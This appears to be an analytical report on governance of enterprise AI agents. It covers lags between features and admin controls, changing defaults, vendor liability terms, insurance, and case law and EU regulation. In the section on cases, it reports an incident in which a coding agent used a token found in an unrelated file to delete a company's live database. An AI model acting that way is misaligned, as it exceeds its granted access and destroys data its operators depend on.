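| Feature and customers | Feature arrived | Control | Control arrived | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
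| Cowork, Team and Enterprise | January 23, 2026 | Switch for the whole organization | Same day | 0 days |
| Cowork, Enterprise | January 23 | Group roles and group spending limits | April 9 | 76 days |
| Cowork, Enterprise | January 23 | Connector permissions for each role | May 28 | 125 days |
| Cowork, Enterprise | January 23 | Transcripts in the Compliance API | August 11 (beta) | 200 days |
| Cowork, Team | January 23 | Group roles | Not available by late November | 10 months so far |
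| Scheduled tasks in Cowork, Enterprise | February 25 | Permission for each role | After September 14 | More than 200 days |
| Write tools for Microsoft 365 in Claude | July 7 | Owner's switch | Same day | 0 days |
| Computer use, Team and Enterprise | November | Owner's switch | With the feature | 0 days |
| ChatGPT workspace agents, Enterprise | April | Roles, approvals and compliance logs | By April 29 | Less than a month |
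| ChatGPT workspace agents, Enterprise | April | Budget for a single agent | Not listed in October | More than 5 months so far |
| GitHub custom agents | October 28, 2025 | Rule that protects agents' definition files from edits | Same day | 0 days |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | No date established | Audit logs, browsing limits and quotas | By July 2026 | Unknown |

Cowork launched with an off switch, but finer permissions took two to four months and transcripts took more than six. OpenAI was quicker to offer roles and logs for its workspace agents, probably because it added the agents to ChatGPT, which already had both. OpenAI says the agents inherit ChatGPT's existing controls over identity, roles and apps. Cowork began as a desktop program that stored its history locally, so Anthropic's existing chat records didn't cover it. ChatGPT had no similar control to build on for single-agent budgets,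 which may explain why those are taking longer.

GitHub's *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* announced that the company's console for managing agents was open to all Enterprise Cloud customers with Copilot on October 28, 2025. General release followed on February 26, 2026. The 121 days between those dates are not a control lag, because customers could already use the console during the preview. The lag would run from the arrival of GitHub's coding agent, which predates the console.

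A control in preview may also cover less than its name suggests. GitHub's allowlist for MCP servers first worked only in the test version of Visual Studio Code, so it didn't restrict developers using the ordinary version. When the rest of the console reached general release, GitHub kept the allowlist in preview so it could design one that worked better across large companies. That work took until August, more than nine months after the first preview.

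VisualSP cites July 2026 governance documentation for Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that covers audit logs, browsing and quotas. The controls therefore existed by July, but the documentation doesn't show how long customers had waited for them.

Readers can't use the table to rank the vendors. Anthropic accounts for more than half of the entries largely because it publishes dated release notes and outsiders have archived its help pages. Two of Anthropic's entries also rely on a control's absence from the documentation, and a setting can exist before anyone documents it.

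### What vendors don't publish

Many agents have too little public documentation for outsiders to calculate how far controls trail new features. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents chosen from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat products, five were browser agents and 13 were enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demos, without testing the agents' behavior. A second author reviewed every entry. The developers then had four weeks to correct the results, but only 23% responded, and they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

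Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, including guardrails, sandboxing, safety evaluations and outside testing. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields across the 30 agents (56%). Enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight.

An empty field doesn't prove that a control is missing. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Vendors may also share security documents only with customers who ask. Anthropic, for example, requires an access request to see a detailed description of Cowork's desktop security, according to Harmonic Security. Several fields concern testing, so they could be empty even for a product with excellent roles and spending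 caps.

A published description also doesn't prove that a control works. The Index stops at the end of 2025, before Cowork and ChatGPT workspace agents existed, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved since then. Its figures show that buyers could learn little from public sources. A company comparing two enterprise platforms would often have had to ask each vendor directly for written answers about safeguards.

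### Features that waited

Anthropic sometimes holds a feature back from companies. Computer use, which lets Claude open programs, point and click on an employee's own screen, became available to Pro and Max subscribers on March 23, 2026. In September it still had no controls for administrators, and Anthropic didn't offer it to Team or Enterprise customers. On a web page in late November, Anthropic described it as available to those customers once an owner turns it on, with a gradual rollout. The October 30 version of that page didn't mention it, so companies probably waited at least 221 days longer than individuals.

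The control lag is nevertheless zero, because the switch came with the feature. Anthropic doesn't explain the wait, but it may have wanted to build the switch first, make computer use more reliable, or both.

While a company waited, an employee who wanted computer use could get it through a personal subscription, possibly on a company laptop, and the employer's Claude settings wouldn't apply. As released, computer use works only in Anthropic's combined chat and agent product, so a company that wants it has to adopt that product too.

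Other features arrived with their controls. When Anthropic let Claude send email and edit files through its Microsoft 365 connector in July, a company's Microsoft administrator had to consent and a Claude administrator had to enable the new tools before anyone could use them. Organization-wide settings for individual connector tools had existed since April, so a company could allow drafts but block sending from the first day. General settings like these can shorten the lag between future features and their controls.

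### Defaults that changed

A company can also lose a restriction without anyone there changing a setting. When Anthropic added a browser to its desktop app on August 26, it announced in *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* that the browser would be on by default for Team customers and that Enterprise administrators could turn it on. The Next Web's *Claude now has its own browser* (2026) reported that it was on by default for Enterprise too, but Anthropic's help page at the time listed it as off.

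Fifteen days later, on September 10, the built-in browser and the Chrome extension both became on by default for Enterprise plans, according to Harmonic Security. Anthropic's *Set up browser use in Claude Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans* says the built-in browser turns on by default "unless you've turned it off".

That exception may not protect an owner who checked the setting in August, saw that the browser was off and decided to leave it that way, because the owner hadn't turned anything off. Someone still has to install the Chrome extension, but the built-in browser comes with the desktop app.

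The browser's control lag appears to be zero, since owners had a switch for it from the first day. But control lag doesn't capture changes to default settings, so customers have to track those separately. It can also miss delays in controls for smaller features within a larger one. From the start, employees could copy their logins from another browser into Claude's, but on October 5 Anthropic's help page listed no way for a company to block this. By November, Anthropic had documented a setting for it, which is on by default. If the setting was new, the lag was more than 40 days.

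Anthropic is moving Enterprise customers to automatic approval. On October 30, it listed the setting that starts new tasks in automatic mode as off by default for these customers. By late November the setting was on by default, although it doesn't yet change how most Enterprise tasks start.

Defaults can also change in connected products. Box, a file-storage company, told customers in *ChatGPT and Claude moving to Added by Default on September 8* that both integrations would appear automatically unless an administrator had already blocked them. Customers could opt out before that date, and employees still had to sign in to their own ChatGPT or Claude accounts. But an administrator who watched only Claude's settings could have missed the change.

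### Why controls come later

Competition may explain the lag, because a vendor that waits until every control is ready could lose customers to one that doesn't. Nolan's report presented Cowork as a threat to dozens of startups. Anthropic extended Cowork from its first subscribers to companies in 11 days, but that speed is weak evidence that competition was the motive, because a vendor with no rivals might also want to sell a popular product quickly.

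Competition can also speed up controls, since some large customers won't buy without them. That demand may explain which customers get controls. Anthropic put roles and transcripts in its Enterprise plan, and after ten months Team customers still had neither. The difficulty of building controls doesn't fully explain this gap, because Anthropic could have given them to Team customers once they were ready.

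In its own account, Anthropic emphasizes learning from use. When it announced group roles, it said early business customers had wanted to extend Cowork beyond one team, which raised questions about access, spending and visibility. This explanation is plausible for detailed controls, because a vendor can better decide how finely to divide connector permissions after seeing which connectors people use and what goes wrong.

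The need to learn from early use is a poor explanation for the missing records. Anthropic already offered audit logs and the Compliance API for chats, and it listed Cowork's absence from them as a limitation during the preview, so it didn't need months of observation to learn that companies wanted records. Engineering time is a better explanation, because a local agent's activity takes more work to capture than a chat on the vendor's servers. But Anthropic could still have kept learning from companies that chose to join the preview while leaving Cowork off for the rest.

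The preview label partly justifies the lag, since vendors use it to warn customers that a product is unfinished, and Anthropic's warnings about Cowork were unusually specific. But apart from any effect on customers' legal rights, the label protects only companies that notice it. Cowork was on by default, so employees could be using an unfinished agent even if the owner had never opened the help page. OpenAI's workspace agents, by contrast, were off by default for Enterprise customers at launch.

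### Can customers just switch it off?

Vendors can answer that nobody has to use a feature before its controls are ready. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* reports that the university disabled Cowork for everyone in its Claude Enterprise organization, despite seeing "compelling productivity potential" in it. The university's most critical concern was the lack of audit log and Compliance API coverage. Other customers can do the same if they follow the documentation and can manage without the feature.

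Before April 9, however, the supplier couldn't use the switch to give Cowork only to five people in finance. It had to allow Cowork for all its employees and accept the risk, block it for all of them and lose the benefit, or ask Anthropic for an exception. A cautious company would normally run a small trial to find out whether it needs more controls, but the switch alone didn't allow one.

Some features, such as projects in Cowork, can't be turned off separately. This was true in March and still true in late November, so a company that wants to disable projects has to turn off all of Cowork.

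Owners may not know that a feature has arrived. In March, Anthropic announced Dispatch, which lets an employee direct Cowork from a phone, for Pro and Max subscribers only. On September 10, Harmonic Security found it running on a Team account, with no documented switch for administrators. An owner who relied on Anthropic's documentation would have had no reason to look for it.

Switching a feature off also doesn't provide a record of its earlier use. If the supplier had discovered in March that employees had been using Cowork since January, it could have stopped them that day. But to find out what the agent had done, it would have had to collect the histories from each employee's computer, assuming nobody had deleted them.

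The defence also requires someone to monitor for changes. Harmonic Security recommends reading Anthropic's change logs and checking for new role capabilities every month, because these change faster than the help pages. A bank can assign that work to a team, but at a 300-person supplier it may fall to one administrator who also has other IT duties.

Much of this burden depends on whether new features are on by default. If they are, a company that misses an announcement has an agent working in its files that nobody there decided to allow, whereas with the feature off by default it would go without it for a while.

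## What vendor contracts say about losses

Under the business terms that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, the vendor usually has to pay little or nothing when an agent causes a loss. Microsoft also leaves customers responsible for the agents they create. The vendors' most generous promises concern copyright and similar claims, which have little to do with a wrong email or a leaked list of debtors. Large customers can negotiate, but a 300-person company will probably have to accept the published terms.

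### Who answers for an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account" (clause D.5, "Service Account"). The clause does not distinguish between an email an employee writes and one an agent sends. Under clause D.3, the customer also decides when a person should review Claude's output before anyone uses it. Anthropic's online copy from late November 2026 is undated, but in May ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, gave the effective date as June 17, 2025, about seven months before Cowork existed.

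OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section specifically for agents (section 14, "Dots and Agentic Features"). The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give these features and is responsible for their actions. It must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does. If the linen supplier's analyst published the invoice agent with "Never ask" and it emailed a thief's bank details to 40 hotels, OpenAI could argue that the supplier had failed to provide this oversight.

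This division is reasonable up to a point, because OpenAI can't know which invoices are correct or how much a mistake would cost. It is harder to defend when the customer wanted a limit that OpenAI doesn't offer, such as a budget for one agent, because the customer is still responsible for setting "appropriate limits".

Microsoft's August 2026 Product Terms make the customer responsible for the "design, development and use" of any agent it creates with Microsoft's AI services, even if it starts from a Microsoft template. That wording fits an agent built in Copilot Studio better than Copilot Cowork, which Microsoft built itself. But Microsoft's general customer agreement makes the customer responsible for any use by its employees that breaks the agreement. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions to the section on responsible AI use between May and November, so a customer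 should keep a copy of the version it signed.

GitHub replaced its Copilot terms on March 5, 2026 with Generative AI Services Terms, which Microsoft describes as similar to its own. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, companies that buy GitHub through Microsoft have a Microsoft agreement instead of GitHub's general terms.

Anthropic accepts no responsibility for features that other companies provide through its products (clause A.2), and OpenAI's customers use apps at their own risk. If another company's ledger connector returned the wrong balances, the supplier would have to seek compensation from that company.

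### Promises about security

OpenAI's Services Agreement contains the most specific promises. OpenAI agrees to follow its published security measures (clause 5.1) and to provide an independent audit report once a year on request. It also warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" (clause 12.1). These clauses appear in the May 2025 version and in one that the US government approved in April 2026. ConductAtlas (2026) dates the current general version to January 1, 2026.

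The documentation warranty could help a customer whose controls fail. If OpenAI's help page says that an agent asks for approval before write actions, and a bug lets it send email without asking, the customer can argue that OpenAI breached the warranty. It can't argue this about a control that OpenAI never documented. Customers should save dated copies of the help pages they rely on, since vendors rewrite them often.

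Anthropic promises to protect customers' confidential content with at least reasonable care (clause E.2). Otherwise it provides its services "as is" and expressly doesn't warrant that Claude's output is accurate or free of errors. A customer would therefore find it difficult to claim for losses caused by an email that gives the wrong balance.

Some contractual commitments also appear to trail a product's release. Microsoft's data protection addendum applies to most of its online services, and its terms describe security practices in more detail for a list of services called Core Online Services. Microsoft added terms for Agent 365 on May 1, 2026, but didn't add the product to that list until November 1, 184 days later.

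### Preview features

OpenAI accepts "no liability" for anything it labels alpha, beta, preview or early access (clause 12.3, "Beta Services"). Its usual security measures and audits don't apply to these features, and its *Service terms* exclude them from every indemnity (a promise to cover the cost of a third party's claim).

In a reseller's copy of its Cloud Agreement, Microsoft offers previews "with all faults" and excludes them from its limited warranties. Some of the controls customers want are previews, including Microsoft's risk rating for agents. If a customer relied on that rating to stop an agent and the rating failed, the customer would have no warranty claim under terms like these.

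GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced that, from July 9, 2025, GitHub would extend its indemnity for these customers to preview software and its output, without the usual ceiling. But GitHub's pre-release terms forbid customers to use such software in live production systems or on live customer data, so the indemnity is most useful for trials.

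Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* have no separate rule for previews, but they incorporate further terms for specific services. A customer should check those terms before turning on a beta feature.

### What the indemnities cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all promise to defend customers against claims that the AI's output infringes someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's indemnity for output doesn't apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features, and Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment requires that the customer hasn't disabled or evaded the content filters. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining Claude with other companies' technology, as an agent with connectors normally does.

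None of these promises covers a mistaken order or a hotel's complaint that a competitor saw its balance.

The customer also indemnifies the vendor. Under OpenAI's clause 13.2, the customer covers claims related to its content, including what employees enter and what the AI produces. If a hotel paid the thief and sued OpenAI over the email, the supplier could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The liability cap in OpenAI's contract doesn't apply to this obligation. Anthropic's indemnity clause is narrower, covering claims about the customer's inputs and data or about use that breaks certain terms.

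Some of these duties are expanding to include agents. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended the indemnity its customers owe it to cover breaches involving AI agents, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas. Microsoft's customers owe it an unlimited indemnity for "High-Risk Use", even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. The term covers uses where a failure could injure someone or damage property or the environment. An agent that controls a laundry's boilers might qualify, but one that handles invoices does not.

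### Ceilings on liability

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Customer responsible | Customer responsible, with a duty of oversight | Customer responsible for agents it creates | Terms similar to Microsoft's |
| Security | Reasonable care with confidential content | Published measures; product matches its documentation | Data protection addendum | Data protection agreement |
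| Previews | No separate rule in the main terms | No liability and no indemnity | "As is" and outside the warranties | Indemnity for volume customers; no production use |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, with filters left on | Includes previews for volume customers |
| Ceiling | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence and some other cases | Check the customer's own licensing agreement | Check the customer's own agreement; doesn't limit the preview indemnity |

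Anthropic (clause L.3) and OpenAI (clause 14) both exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap expressly applies to negligence, and its only exception is for the indemnities. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's current terms also make an exception for gross negligence and willful misconduct. The law can override some of these limits.

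Outside the exceptions, the calculation is:

recovery = the smaller of (direct loss the vendor caused) and (fees paid in the previous 12 months)

Suppose the linen supplier pays $120,000 a year for its agents. A fault in the vendor's software causes it to skip the approval step, and 40 hotels receive the thief's bank details. Each hotel pays the thief $22,500, and the supplier loses $900,000 because it writes off the invoices to keep its customers.

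| Situation | Vendor pays | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor at fault, and the loss counts as direct | $120,000 | $780,000 |
| Vendor at fault, but the loss counts as excluded lost revenue | $0 | $900,000 |
| Contract places the fault with the supplier | $0 | $900,000 |
| The feature was an OpenAI beta | $0 | $900,000 |
| OpenAI was grossly negligent, and the loss counts as direct | $900,000 | $0 |
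| The loss is instead a copyright judgment that the indemnity covers | $900,000 | $0 |

Even if the vendor is proven to be at fault, the supplier recovers at most 13% of its loss in the ordinary case. It could easily get nothing, because Anthropic's terms exclude lost revenue and the vendor could argue that unpaid invoices are lost revenue. The supplier would also have to go to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and under OpenAI's terms the party that starts arbitration pays the filing fees.

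The liability cap is lowest for new customers because they have paid the least in fees. If the supplier pays $10,000 a month and the emails go out after two months, it can recover at most $20,000. A customer that adopts an agent early may therefore have the least protection as well as the fewest controls.

Vendors have reason to insist on a liability cap, since a company that charges $120,000 can't insure every payment its customers handle. But fees are a poor measure of the risk, which depends on what the agent can access. An agent with access to a large ledger can cause the same loss whether the customer has paid for two months or two years.

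### Health data: when a setting decides coverage

Under HIPAA, a clinic generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patients' data for it. Anthropic offers one on its HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan, but signing it isn't enough to cover Cowork.

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic accepts Anthropic's agreement and enables HIPAA for its Claude organization. Cowork starts switched off, but an owner can turn it on. If a receptionist then asked it to sort patients' referral letters, it would work normally, but the agreement wouldn't cover the task. The agreement covers Cowork sessions in the desktop app only after the clinic's "Primary Owner", the top administrator, applies a separate HIPAA configuration to the local versions of Claude Code and Cowork.

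The configuration makes cloud sessions and Claude's built-in browser unavailable, and no setting restores them. Anthropic doesn't let the Primary Owner remove the configuration later. But it also stops employees from mistakenly putting patients' data into an uncovered cloud session. Until the configuration is in place, the clinic can only tell employees to keep patients' data out of Cowork.

According to Anthropic's privacy documentation, the agreement also covers only the organization that accepted it and excludes beta features such as Claude Slides. If a customer signed an agreement for Anthropic's API before December 2, 2025, Anthropic doesn't extend it to the Enterprise plan. A clinic should therefore check its contract, its plan, the configuration and the particular feature before anyone uses patients' data.

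### Terms worth asking for

OpenAI made concessions to one very large customer in an agreement approved on April 30, 2026 by the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. The government doesn't have to indemnify OpenAI, but it warrants instead that its content won't give rise to claims against the company. Agencies get a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for, and both parties must sign any material changes to the contract. The agreement also removes arbitration, but it keeps the 12-month ceiling and the refusal of liability for beta features.

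OpenAI made many of these changes because its standard terms conflicted with procurement law, so a private company has less leverage to get them. The government's version also doesn't secure most of what a customer would need to keep control of new agent features:

- **Notice before new features.** OpenAI's standard agreement promises notice when an update materially reduces what the service does, but not when one adds an ability. Google Cloud gives 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service. A customer worried about agents needs notice of additions, perhaps 30 days before they reach its employees.
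- **New features off by default.** None of these agreements promises this. New terms can even arrive with a feature, because OpenAI's updated terms for a feature launched after the customer signed take effect when the customer first uses it. An employee could trigger that without asking anyone.
- **Records at launch.** The agreements don't require a new feature's activity to appear in the customer's records from the first day. A customer could ask that a feature stay off until it does.
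- **Prompt notice of incidents.** Anthropic and OpenAI both require the customer to report a compromised account promptly. Both also incorporate a data processing addendum, where a customer should look for the vendor's duty to report breaches of personal data. It should ask for notice of failed controls as well, since a skipped approval can cost money without exposing anyone's data.
- **Credit for runaway use.** OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans* rules out refunds of credits except where the law requires them or OpenAI confirms that someone compromised an account. An agent that loops all weekend because of a bad instruction doesn't qualify. It is unclear whether prompt injection would, because the attacker misuses the agent without stealing a login.

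A smaller customer may have more success asking for narrow commitments than for a higher limit on the vendor's liability. If the vendor already has a setting that turns new features off, promising to keep them off takes little effort, but raising the limit from $120,000 to $900,000 could require the vendor to pay much more after a loss.

### Insurance

Insurance may cover some of the losses that the contract leaves with the customer, but policies differ. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their general liability policies. But since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered policies for losses from faulty AI tools, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

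General liability policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and some advertising claims, so the supplier would probably have to claim for the false bank details under a cyber or crime policy. Those policies may not cover the loss either. A policy against payment fraud might require that a criminal deceived an employee into sending the company's own money, but here the criminal deceived an agent, and the money belonged to the hotels. The supplier should describe this case to its insurer and get a written answer before connecting the agent to email.

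## How law divides responsibility between employer and vendor

The limits in a vendor's contract bind only the vendor and its customer. If an email from a linen supplier's AI agent leads a hotel to pay a thief, the hotel never agreed to those limits. It will usually claim against the supplier, whose address was on the email, and the supplier then has to recover what it can from the vendor. Courts have so far had little sympathy for companies that blame their AI, but they have said much less about how a company and its vendor should share a loss.

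### Why the employer usually pays first

In many legal systems, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. The employee's choice of tool rarely changes this. An analyst who carelessly approves a reminder containing a thief's bank details is still doing the job the supplier hired them to do.

The hotel's claim is harder to make if none of the supplier's employees was careless. Software isn't an employee, so there may be no employee's wrong for the supplier to answer for. The hotel would then have to rely on its own contract with the supplier or show that the supplier itself was careless, for example by letting the agent send emails that nobody reviewed. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues for a simpler rule, under which the law would treat AI agents as agents of whoever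 deploys them, much as it treats a person who acts in a company's name.

A small Canadian case comes close to that rule. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, and the airline refused. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

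A lack of evidence also hurt Air Canada's case. It relied on contract terms that it never produced, so that defence failed. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A tribunal could similarly draw an inference against an employer that can't produce an agent's records, unless the employer has a good explanation, which might be that the vendor never offered a log.

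The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts don't have to follow it. It concerns what a chatbot told a customer, not something an agent did, and it doesn't mention whether another company supplied the chatbot.

German courts have reasoned similarly. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misleading claims and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. In June 2026, another German court attributed Google's AI search summaries to Google itself. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the court found that a disclaimer telling users to check the answers wasn't enough. Google said it would appeal. If other courts take the same view, the supplier won't get much protection from a line at the bottom of its reminders saying that AI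 can make mistakes.

### California rules out one defence

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316 and in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both vendors and their customers.

A defendant can still dispute that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and can point to someone else's fault. If a hotel sued both the supplier and the vendor, neither could argue that the agent acted on its own, but the supplier could argue that a bug skipped the approval step, and the vendor could argue that the supplier had set the agent to "Never ask".

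According to the legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), nobody had yet tested the autonomy defence in court, so the law is largely preventive. TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that it risked making companies strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. That seems overstated, because the injured person still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim, and the final text expressly preserves the other defences.

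A company's responsibility will therefore depend heavily on what it should have foreseen. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. Vendors' warnings make jurors more likely to find the conduct foreseeable. Microsoft, for example, tells customers that Copilot Cowork may misread vague instructions, so a customer can't easily claim that a misreading was unexpected.

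Negligence law also leaves a gap, because a person harmed by an agent might recover nothing if everyone took reasonable care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan proposal by some US senators to go further than current law and impose civil and criminal liability on both makers and users of advanced AI when people misuse it.

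### Cases about agents' actions

The most prominent appeals court decision on an AI agent so far concerns shopping. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order) that kept Perplexity's Comet agent off Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, set the injunction aside on August 4, 2026. In *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum*, Vaughn interprets the ruling as making users, not developers, liable for what their agents do.

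An employer should be careful with that reading. The ruling isn't a final decision in the case, as Goryachev points out in a blog post. The order also addressed whether an agent could use Amazon's site, not who compensates someone the agent has harmed. If later courts adopted Vaughn's reading, employers would probably carry more of the risk, since they are the users.

Regulators also seem unwilling to blame the software. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position is not a binding rule.

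Brinsa also describes an incident that shows how several companies can contribute to one loss. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem while working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage containing the live database. A court could ask different companies why the token was in that file, why it allowed deletion, and why the agent didn't need approval first.

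### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the employer and the vendor different duties. The employer is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. The vendor is normally its "processor", which handles the data on the controller's documented instructions.

The controller must have a lawful reason for using the data and choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees. Both must keep the data secure. If data leaks, the processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

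A person who suffers harm can claim full compensation from either company if that company is at all responsible, and the company that pays can then claim the other's share. But a processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If the analyst tells the agent to email a guesthouse owner's balance to the wrong person, the vendor has probably done neither.

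### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the customer a "deployer". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act has no separate category for agents but that its existing rules cover them. It describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed several of the Act's dates. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The timetable is now:

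| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation, and a duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the 2026 amendments softened |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency rules for AI that interacts with people or generates content |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; deadline for older systems to mark generated content |
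| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and education |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Sending invoice reminders to hotels is unlikely to count as high-risk. But a manager could ask the same agent to rank job applicants, and the high-risk rules will apply to recruitment from December 2027. The vendor's marketing partly determines who then has the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose product as high-risk if its vendor presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

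If a vendor clearly rules out recruitment everywhere it describes its agent's uses, a customer that uses the agent to recruit may become the provider and take on the provider's much heavier duties. Under the amended Act, the original vendor normally has to help a new provider with documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. These exclusions could therefore leave an employer with a provider's duties and no right to the vendor's help.

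These guidelines aren't binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider to build in automatic logging and ways for people to oversee and stop the system. This is one of the few places where the law makes a vendor supply the controls that customers ask for. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties, which include assigning competent people to oversee the system, monitoring it, and suspending it if it appears to present a risk. An employer must also tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

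Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A company that can download a vendor's logs should keep its own copy if the vendor deletes them after 30 days. A company that receives no logs has none to keep, but it must still show that someone oversees the agent. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove this. The association recommends specifying who the reviewer is, what triggers an intervention and how problems reach someone with authority.

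According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Act's high-risk rules don't apply to a system already lawfully on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Vendors update agents so often that this exemption may not last long.

Which authority enforces the Act depends on who made the model. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems, such as Claude Cowork, whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. That rule doesn't seem to apply when Microsoft's Copilot Cowork runs on an Anthropic model, so a national authority may be responsible instead. In either case, the Act's fines don't compensate the hotel.

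### Defective products: the rules from December 9, 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, which expressly include software, without proof that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Some guides still say December 9, the date given before a correction published in May.

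The EU's new Product Liability Directive works through national laws, which member states must have in force by December 9. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found in mid-2026 that many states were behind, so a claimant should check the law in their own country.

Agents already on sale, such as Claude Cowork, remain under the old rules at first. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new ones. Unless product-safety law sets another threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee and creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. An update that lets a chatbot send email might qualify.

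The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives rights only to natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent controlling a laundry's boiler injures a worker | Yes, if a defect caused the injury |
| An agent deletes an employee's family photos from a work laptop | Yes, if a defect caused the deletion, because the employee didn't use the photos for work |
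| An agent deletes the supplier's ledger | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A hotel pays a thief | No, because the hotel is a business and has lost only money |
| An agent leaks a guesthouse owner's debts | Normally no, because nobody has destroyed or corrupted the data; yes if the leak causes medically recognized psychological harm |

A business customer therefore can't use the directive to recover its own losses. It can bring a claim only if it takes over an injured person's right, for example because it compensated that person and national law or a contract transferred the right to it. An insurer can do the same.

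For people it does cover, the directive solves several problems that contracts leave open. The vendor can't exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. It can't pay less because the employer contributed to the harm, although it may pay less if the injured person was at fault. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and must presume the product was defective if the vendor refuses. A court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

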